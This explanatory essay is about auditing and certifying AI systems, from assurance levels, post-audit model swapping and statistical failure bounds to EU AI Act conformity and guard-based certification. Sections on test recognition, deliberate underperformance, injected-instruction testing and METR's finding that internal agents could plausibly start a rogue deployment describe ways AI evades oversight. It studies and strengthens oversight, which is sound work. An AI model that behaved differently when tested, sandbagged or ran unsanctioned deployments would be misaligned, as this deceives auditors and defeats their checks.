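An audit might find that all 14,200 automatic refunds between June and August matched a duplicate charge, and that none of the 400 requests for undeserved refunds sent to the test copy led to a payment. This finding is much narrower than "the assistant is safe". The auditor should also state what would make it expire, because it applies only to the wrapper and payment rules that the auditor tested.

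People in the field define "audit" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for a check of a system's results, usually after release and with the aim of finding fault. They use "assurance" for broader work that also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it. Brundage and colleagues call both auditing, so two companies that each announce an audit may have had very different examinations.

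### Governance, model and application audits

The refund claim concerns one application, but the bank also depends on the company that developed the model. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, propose three connected audits:

- A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility. It needs the deepest access, including documents, premises and staff.
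- A model audit examines the trained model before anyone builds it into a product. It covers at least the model's performance, how easily someone can extract its training data and how well it copes with unexpected inputs. The auditor needs access to the model's parameters and training data.
- An application audit examines a product such as the bank's assistant. The auditor checks whether its purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, and then follows its effects on people over time. Mökander and colleagues think that ordinary access to the application is usually enough.

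Each audit produces information the others can use. The governance audit requires the developer to state what the model is for, and the model audit documents the model's weaknesses. The application auditor can then check whether the bank has taken both into account. The developer can also learn from the application's logs what went wrong in use.

Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits from risk audits. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a system with fixed benchmarks, which makes violations easy to identify and punish. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone don't suit generative AI, because somebody would have to write a standard that covers most of the possible harms. Nobody can write one for a model that other companies adapt to many tasks and that may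 show abilities its developer didn't plan. They therefore recommend risk audits for developers and models, and compliance audits for applications, where laws and industry rules supply many of the benchmarks.

This division works well for the bank's loan classifier but less well for its assistant. A compliance auditor could confirm that the assistant follows the consumer rules without checking whether a sentence written by a stranger can resurface months later through a saved summary. The assistant therefore also needs some open-ended testing.

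The scheme also includes no governance audit of companies that build applications, such as the bank. Mökander and colleagues considered adding one but decided that three audits were a reasonable balance between coverage and effort. Yet unrecorded changes to the bank's refund limits would be a fault in the bank's own governance, and an auditor who can only email the assistant and read its replies is unlikely to discover them.

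### Four levels of assurance

The proposal Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 concerns companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and mainly those that keep their weights secret. It doesn't cover companies that only use these systems, like the bank, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of one of these companies is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it relies on.

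They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files;
- failures of information security, including stolen weights, leaked customer data and sabotage;
- harmful social effects that emerge from use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier systems or didn't cause very significant harm. The second exception is broad enough to include a single false sentence about a £20 refund, though perhaps not thousands of them.

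The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may test the public product while the company runs a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Finally, a company may defend its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor examined.

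Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. They would check hardware because a company that can't account for its computing time may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run.

Since few audits could examine all this in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates.

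| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | The tests revealed no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that need skilled prompting, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment | \$300,000 to \$600,000 | Now |
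| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | The company followed its stated procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | \$1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any process or decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
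| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they can detect carelessness and selective reporting. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, a possibility that only the higher levels address.

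Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Nobody has completed an audit at either of these higher levels, so the conclusions listed for them are design goals. The dates in the table depend on large investments in methods such as reliable tracking of computing use.

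### What queries show and what deeper access adds

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to prove that a system can do something. For example, a single reply containing another customer's balance proves that a bank's email assistant can disclose private data. Finding no such reply is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the auditor can try only a small sample of the possible emails.

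An auditor with access to the weights can also study what the model might do under other conditions. For example, the auditor can train the model further to weaken its refusals and see which abilities it had not shown because it refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safeguards because the results show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. The auditor can also look in the model's activations for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

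Weights don't show what a system has done, so the auditor also needs logs. A developer may report that its model passed a safety test without mentioning four earlier failures, which the test logs would reveal. Interviews can show how people apply the written rules. A company may require a senior manager to approve every release, while its engineers know that the manager approves Friday afternoon submissions without reviewing them.

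Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or model weights. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out a system that lets an auditor run tests without either side revealing its secrets to the other. So far they have tried it only on small AI systems that no customers use.

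Secrecy also protects the auditor's work, because a developer that can read the test questions can train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to keep test inputs or train on them without the auditor's consent.

### When the system changes after the audit

Even if everyone is honest, a finding may be wrong a month later because the system has changed. The bank may have given the assistant a tool for closing accounts, or the host may have changed how its servers choose tokens. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment each finding depends on, and that the finding expire or be downgraded when any of these changes materially.

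They would also match the timing of audits to the speed of change. Auditors could examine governance once or twice a year, review a training run or release when it happens, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. But there is no agreement yet on which changes are large enough to cancel a finding. Few findings would last a week if every small update cancelled them, but if only a new model did, some could remain in force after other changes had made them false. The bank also can't know that a finding about its host has lapsed unless the host reports the change.

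A dishonest company could exploit this by altering its model on purpose after passing. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied how much it could get away with. Their setting resembles the bank's loan classifier. An auditor wants to know whether the classifier approves two groups of applicants equally often, and measures the gap

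$$\mu = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group 2}),$$

which lies between $-1$ and $1$. The auditor submits a set $S$ of applications, and the company answers them honestly. Afterwards the company may switch to another model of the same type, provided it gives the same answers on $S$, because the auditor could repeat those questions.

The room for manipulation is the largest difference in $\mu$ between two models that both fit the answers the auditor saw. Suppose the company uses a type of model so flexible that it can produce any pattern of approvals and refusals. The theorem then states that this room is

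$$2 - \big(P(X \in S \mid \text{group 1}) + P(X \in S \mid \text{group 2})\big),$$

where $X$ is an application drawn at random. For example, let there be 1,000 possible applications, 500 from each group, and let the auditor submit 50 from each. Both probabilities are 0.1, so the room for manipulation is 1.8 out of a possible 2. If the classifier approved the two groups equally during the audit, the company could then approve the other 450 applications from one group and refuse the other 450 from the second. The gap would be 90 percentage points, and every answer the auditor had recorded would still be correct.

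The formula depends on how many applications the auditor submits from each group, but not on which ones. So no way of choosing applications protects better against this manipulation than a random sample with the same number from each group. The same limit applies to an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the company uses, since any pattern of answers is then possible.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no answers, two groups and a finite number of possible inputs. The auditor must know each applicant's group, and the company must know which property the auditor is measuring. Godinot and colleagues extend their argument to more realistic models, which can fit any limited set of answers and remain accurate elsewhere. They again conclude that no auditing method beats random sampling, but their proof gives only a lower limit on the room for manipulation, and two methods can share a lower limit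 without being equally good. The printed limit is also never above zero when the auditor samples the same share of both groups, so it is uninformative in that case.

Their experiments support the general idea that more flexible models are harder to audit. They tried 500 settings of four types of model, from linear models to collections of decision trees, on data about exam results, reoffending and income. They measured flexibility by how well a model could fit random answers, and let the auditor query 10% of each dataset. Room for manipulation grew with flexibility on all three datasets. It came close to its maximum for the most flexible models on the exam and income data, but stayed smaller on the reoffending data, where none of the models was very flexible. The experiments included no language models, which are far more flexible but don't give yes-or-no answers.

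An auditor who returns later has a better chance of detecting a change. In the loan example, 20 new applications from each group would almost certainly reveal it, as long as the company didn't recognise them as the auditor's. An auditor with deeper access could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights file and check at random times that the same file is still running. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade regulators to demand more than the right to send queries.

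### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently during an audit without anyone replacing it. Suppose the assistant wrongly obeys 1% of hostile emails in real use. In an audit, however, it recognises 90% of the test emails as tests and handles all of those correctly. If $f$ is the real failure rate and $r$ the share of tests it recognises, the auditor will observe a failure rate of

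$$(1-r)f = 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.1\%.$$

With 368 test emails, the chance of seeing no failures rises from about 2.5% to 69%. A clean result would have been strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but now it is very weak evidence. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean results would give no evidence of how it behaves with customers. The auditor can't correct for this without knowing $r$, and can't determine $r$ from the model's answers alone.

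A model can behave more carefully in tests than in real use without anything like a plan to deceive. Developers train models on many examples that resemble tests, so a model may have learnt to be especially careful when it sees signs of one, such as an email from "Test Customer 1". The *International AI Safety Report* noted that models are also getting better at telling tests from real use.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. The auditor could base the hostile emails on real complaints and fill the test records with believable transactions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest hiding distinctive markers in the test material. If a later model can reproduce a marker, its developer has probably trained it on the tests.

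Audits can provide stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model can't carry out a cyberattack in a test without the skill to do so, but a model with that skill may fail the test on purpose.

### Whether the model refused or the system blocked the action

Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 emails asking for undeserved refunds, and the model never requests a payment. This shows how the model responded to those emails, but the wrapper's check for a duplicate charge never had to run, so the result would have been the same without it.

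SC Media says organisations testing AI security commonly make the mistake of concluding that a system would have prevented a forbidden action because its model declined it. The article gives no figures for how often this happens, but the difference between a model declining an action and a system preventing it matters a great deal for the bank.

To test the wrapper, the auditor can replace the model in the test copy with a small program that requests an undeserved refund every time. If the wrapper pays, the bank has been relying on the model not to make such requests. If it blocks the payment, the bank has protection that doesn't depend on the model. The wrapper is ordinary payment software that applies the same rule to every request, so it won't act differently during a test. The result remains valid when the host updates the model, but not when the bank changes the wrapper.

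The same method works for customer records. The records search may wrongly return another customer's balance, which the model then leaves out of its reply. An auditor who reads only the reply would miss the error. With the model removed, the auditor can request another customer's account directly and check whether the search returns it.

The assistant's written advice usually has no such barrier to test, so the auditor still has to judge samples of it.

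### An assessment of four developers in 2026

Four of the best-known AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have let the evaluation organisation METR examine more than their public products. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how the companies used those models.

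METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing. METR also said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Testing only the public products could not have supported this conclusion, because the risk came from internal models and how employees used them. But METR examined one kind of danger for about a month, which is closer to the limited end of Brundage and colleagues' scale than to years of continuous oversight. The bank would learn little from this review about whether a rented model leaks customers' data. The finding also describes the models and precautions of early 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR investigated separately and published its findings on 26 August. Brundage and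 colleagues recommend such a new review after a serious incident.

METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. This means no fee depends on a favourable result. But METR still needs the companies' cooperation for its next assessment, and a company that dislikes a finding could refuse.

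### Independence, standards and understanding

Supporters of auditing can point to cases where outsiders led companies to correct problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in new models, which the developers fixed before release. Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs and made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their software after the researchers published the results. The researchers had only outside access to the software, but they could check its guesses against clear right and wrong answers.

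Access alone isn't enough if auditors fear losing a client. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, had access to the accounts. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they examine and to wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and its client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

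Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Such a threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm that audited only five of them, for equal fees, would receive 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a higher threshold may be necessary.

People who promote auditing have interests of their own. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit institute AVERI alongside the proposal. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if audits made AI easier to insure. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute mainly aims to make audits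 possible rather than become the auditor itself, though it plans some pilot projects. Finding enough qualified auditors is another challenge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Many people with the right skills own shares in the companies that need auditing.

Critics doubt that even a skilled, independent auditor would have adequate standards and records to work from. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI auditing lacks the standard tools, measures and established expertise found in finance or healthcare. Developers often treat documentation as optional because they move quickly from one project to the next, so the records an auditor needs may not exist. Brundage and colleagues agree that frontier AI lacks a generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria.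 Mökander and colleagues add that a score such as 7 out of 10 for robustness has no clear meaning, and that companies may optimise for any measure that auditors widely adopt.

Better access and independence can't solve this problem, because auditors would still have few accepted limits to judge the results against. The criticism is much weaker for claims about refunds, access rights or whether a company ran the tests it reported, because auditors can check these claims against records, as auditors in other industries do.

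A newer worry is that developers' staff may not understand the work they approve. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, a person must supervise this work and approve the results, but doesn't have to understand them. An auditor who interviews someone who approved results without understanding them may learn little about what the company has built.

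Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would examine the people instead of the product. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. The meeting would resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. No one would have to know everything, but at least one person would have to understand each important aspect. A group that failed would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until it could show enough understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release products. Contributors could appeal.

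The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was growing while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are under strain, but comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, and the companies' private projects may differ. The study also doesn't show that comprehension audits would reduce faults. The main advantage of these audits is that they would give companies a definite stopping point, which statistics on how much code AI writes don't provide.

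To pass the examination, contributors would need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process they followed, and a good grasp of their main results. They wouldn't have to explain the causes of a model's behaviour beyond what experts in the field generally know, because otherwise nobody could pass. A team could therefore pass and still be unable to explain why its model gave one of the bank's customers the wrong refund deadline.

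## What a certificate can and cannot promise

An audit report may qualify every finding by stating what the auditor couldn't see. A certificate omits most of these qualifications, so its reader needs to know whether the issuer examined an organisation's procedures, a product or one measured property of a system.

| What the issuer examined | Example | What the issuer states | What may still be true |
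|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation manages its AI as the standard requires | Its assistant often gives customers false information |
| A product | Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | This system met the Act's requirements when someone assessed it | It makes more errors than its users would accept |
| A measured property | Upper limit on a failure rate | In tests of a stated kind, failures were rarer than a stated limit, at a stated confidence | It fails far more often on other kinds of input |

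### Certified procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is for anyone who develops, provides or uses AI, so the bank and the developer of its model could each obtain a certificate. According to DQS, a company that sells this certification, an accredited body audits the organisation in two stages, issues a certificate if the organisation meets the standard, and returns for periodic checks. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), is meant to keep certifiers competent and consistent.

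At the bank, a certifier would check whether someone is responsible for the assistant, whether staff assess its risks by a defined method, and whether they act on what they find. These checks could well reveal that three departments change the loan threshold without recording it. But the bank largely sets its own limits. If it decides that one false reply in a hundred is acceptable, records its reasons and monitors the rate, it could satisfy the standard while sending 100 false replies a day. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which deals with an organisation's practices, from the EU AI Act, which deals with individual systems and their safety as products.

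### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to show, through a conformity assessment, that each system meets rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The CE mark on a loan classifier would therefore be the provider's own statement that it meets the rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites legal scholars who regard this reliance on self-assessment as a central weakness of the Act.

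The bank's loan classifier is high-risk because the Act lists credit scoring. Its assistant probably isn't, because answering complaints and refunding double charges aren't on the list. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system by its intended purpose, even if a person approves each decision. The guidelines also treat connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If the assistant started summarising customers' emails for the loan classifier, the two could become a single high-risk system.

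A loan system with two possible outputs, approve or refuse, needs a conformity assessment, while a letter-writing assistant with $10^{500}$ possible replies doesn't. This is defensible, since a refused loan can harm someone much more than a clumsy letter. But a customer can't infer from the absence of an assessment how easily strangers can manipulate the assistant.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that systems already in service on the new dates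 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced a loan classifier in November 2027 and left its design alone could therefore avoid the assessment for years.

Once the European Commission has reviewed a European standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission stated when it requested the standards that the presumption extends only to those requirements.

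One such standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It covers the provider's quality management system, which is again a matter of procedures, so a provider can follow it without showing that a particular classifier is accurate or hard to attack. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the European bodies that wrote the standard, therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

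The standards closer to the product were still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging all went out for comment in May. Publication was listed for January 2027 for *prEN 18282* and May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the usual final vote on a standard if the comment stage went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments will then go into the next version, so some standards may be published with known objections unanswered.

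### Certificates for AI agents

Some newer certificates combine a review of procedures with tests of the system itself. In 2025 the AI Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1. This certificate covers data protection, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to make the agent leak data, obey injected instructions, invent facts or misuse its tools, and they repeat the tests at least every three months. Such a certificate is much closer to what the bank's customers want to know than one for procedures alone.

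Certificate sellers have mixed incentives. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes a claim, so it has a reason to test well. But it also earns premiums from companies that pass, and it has less reason to look for harms its policies exclude. A company that sells only assessments, such as the one Ruddell founded to measure governability, doesn't pay claims.

In any attack test, "no successful attacks" means very little unless the seller discloses how many attempts the testers had and which model version they attacked.

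### How much a clean test can prove

As in Cheng and colleagues' sampling bound, a system that fails each independent test with probability $p$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

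The table shows how many failures a clean result still allows.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 uses | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 |

For the bank, with its 10,000 emails a day, 300,000 clean tests would be reassuring. But if the company that hosts the model handles 10 million requests a day, the same result would still allow up to 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero.

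Tests on this scale are practical if software can judge the results. If a person needs a minute to check each reply, checking 300,000 replies takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

A single failure raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so the tester needs about 474,000 tests instead of 300,000 to support the same limit. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 300,000 tests. If a developer submits 14 slightly different versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$. A passing version's certificate would look the same as one earned at the first attempt, so an issuer should disclose the earlier failures.

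### The limits that software engineers found

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because they want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish such a rate for software because it would take far too long. They added that running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently.

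Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how well a clean record predicts the future. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a system beforehand and treats all failure rates $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\; t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

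If $s = t$, this is one half. On this reasoning, after one clean month the bank has an even chance of another and a one-in-thirteen chance of a clean year.

Yet aircraft software does get certified, and its safety record is excellent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the confidence comes mainly from examining how engineers designed and built the software. If that examination makes them 95% sure that the software has no faults, then $n$ hours of testing without a failure justify expecting about $10n$ more. Little of this confidence comes from the testing. The engineers were already 95% sure before it began, and afterward the chance of $10n$ more failure-free hours is at least 96%, however often a fault would cause failures.

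Certifiers can then extend their confidence in steps. A new aircraft type has few planes in its first year, so they need to cover perhaps only 100,000 flight hours, for which 10,000 hours of testing are enough. A clean record in the first year supports confidence in the second.

Nobody can supply the initial 95% for a large language model, because nobody understands its weights the way an engineer understands a flight-control program. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present. The certifier therefore has only the test results, which depend on assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

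**Attackers choose their inputs.** The bound applies to ordinary emails drawn at random, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker can make the assistant fail with a rare sentence that the tests missed.

**Use changes.** Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 1,000 emails about foreign currency and on no others. If 1% of emails are about foreign currency, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the bank then launches a travel card and that share rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to 1 in 5,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

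**Updates replace the tested version.** A clean record, like an audit finding, describes only the version tested. After an update, the old results may still be relevant, but the $3/n$ formula no longer applies to them.

**Tests may not be independent.** Rewording 30 complaints 10,000 times each produces 300,000 emails, but these cover far fewer situations than 300,000 separate complaints would.

### A failure rate as a legal standard

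Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to require a measured limit anyway. They argue that existing rules, including the EU AI Act, demand acceptable risk without saying what level is acceptable or how to verify it. Their framework has two stages:

1. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a perturbation domain $\varepsilon$, which is the range of input variations the system must handle.
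2. The developer uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than $\delta$.

RoMA tests how an image classifier responds to small random disturbances in a single picture. It disturbs the picture many times, each time recording the highest score the classifier gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the classifier would choose a wrong answer. Its extension, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly chosen pictures of one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the classifier's weights.

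The bell curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. In tests on small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than one percentage point and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency-braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. If $\omega_i$ is how often the camera meets disturbance $i$, the developer must show that

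$$\sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta.$$

This is a sensible way to divide up a risk, but Levy and Perl describe only the procedure and report no measured failure rate for any braking system. The numbers also suggest that nobody could complete it. By the inequality they use for the sampling margin, a bound of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence requires at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

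pictures. Processing a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years, before counting the disturbed copies of each picture.

The bell curve doesn't help enough either. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the centre, but a sample of 1,000 rarely reaches beyond three or four, so checking that the sample fits the curve provides little evidence about events that far out. An error of up to one percentage point is excellent for comparing networks, but it can be ten million times larger than the one-in-a-billion limit.

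The framework is far more practical with a limit such as 1 in 1,000. It also has an advantage over a certificate for procedures, because an authority must state publicly how many failures it will accept, and anyone can repeat the test. Levy and Perl state that it covers accidental disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

### What could replace the perturbation domain for language

For a camera, $\varepsilon$ has a natural meaning, since a slightly noisy picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. But a small change to an email can reverse its meaning. "You charged me twice" and "You charged me once" differ by one word but call for different refunds. Two emails can also make the same request without sharing a sentence.

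Typing errors are one kind of variation a developer could test. When researchers changed single characters at random, language models' scores often failed to follow a bell curve, which removes RoMA's formal guarantee. RoMA's estimates were still close in the cases the researchers could check exactly, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning, which usually produces scores that do follow the curve. But a developer who chooses variations because they suit the method may certify a risk that customers don't face. Word replacement also doesn't cover hostile emails, which differ from genuine complaints by more than a few words.

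RoMA is also difficult to apply to open-ended outputs. It depends on finding the highest-scoring wrong answer, which requires a list of answers with one correct entry, and no such list exists for an output such as a letter to a customer.

A more promising replacement is to group both inputs and outputs by meaning. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026), a mathematical framework for AI systems that write programs, treats two instructions as equivalent if they ask for the same thing, and two results as equivalent if a chosen "observer" can't tell them apart. Which results count as equivalent therefore depends on what the observer records. An observer that records only a program's answer can't distinguish a program that sorts a copy of a list from one that overwrites the original. At the bank, an observer that records only the amount of a refund would accept a payment to the wrong account.

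Someone still has to decide which emails count as equivalent and how often each kind arrives. The perturbation domain is then a sample of realistic emails with a rule for judging the replies, so the certificate is subject to the $3/n$ rule and all its assumptions.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics go further and claim that mathematics makes certifying AI impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which also limits guards that check programs. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

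The bank's refunds illustrate the proof. Given any program $Q$, we can build a new one that first runs $Q$ and then refunds £1 million. The new program makes the bad refund only if $Q$ finishes. A perfect certifier for refund programs could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

This rules out a universal certifier that never errs and never gives up. It leaves several useful things possible:

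- A programmer can prove that one particular program never refunds more than £50.
- A certifier can approve some programs, reject others and answer "don't know" for the rest.
- Programmers can write in a restricted language in which the property is always checkable.
- Ordinary software can check each action as it happens, without predicting what the program will do next.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to a fixed model that reads and writes texts of limited length. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice nobody can try $10^{500}$ emails, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a better method might reduce. An agent that can run its own programs comes closer to the theorem's conditions.

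Buono (2026) claims a broader barrier in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, a preprint by an independent researcher. The preprint is mainly about P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Buono argues that for some properties, certifying one program would settle a question about many unrelated programs, and that no uniform method can certify such properties. He stresses that individual programs, such as the sorting routine quicksort, can still be certified, and that his argument doesn't make P versus NP logically undecidable.

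The proof is doubtful even within those limits. Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, but Buono applies it to how long a program takes, which can differ between programs that compute the same thing. One of his properties is "solves a certain hard problem quickly". If P and NP differ, no program has this property, and a method that always answers "no" would be correct. His definition also requires a method that recognises every program with the property, which no practical certifier guarantees. Even a repaired argument would give the bank no reason to abandon a proof about its own refund program.

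### Certifying the guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can certify in the usual way. For example, an AI may fly an unmanned aircraft if a conventional navigation system takes over whenever the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace. The certificate then covers the navigation system.

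Priami proves the general principle for AI that writes programs. A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the requirement. If nothing can take effect without a sound checker's approval, then everything that takes effect meets the requirement, whatever the model proposed. The proof is short because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) draw the same practical conclusion for AI that runs business operations. They warn that "prompts are not enforceable constraints" and want a separate set of rules to govern what the model proposes.

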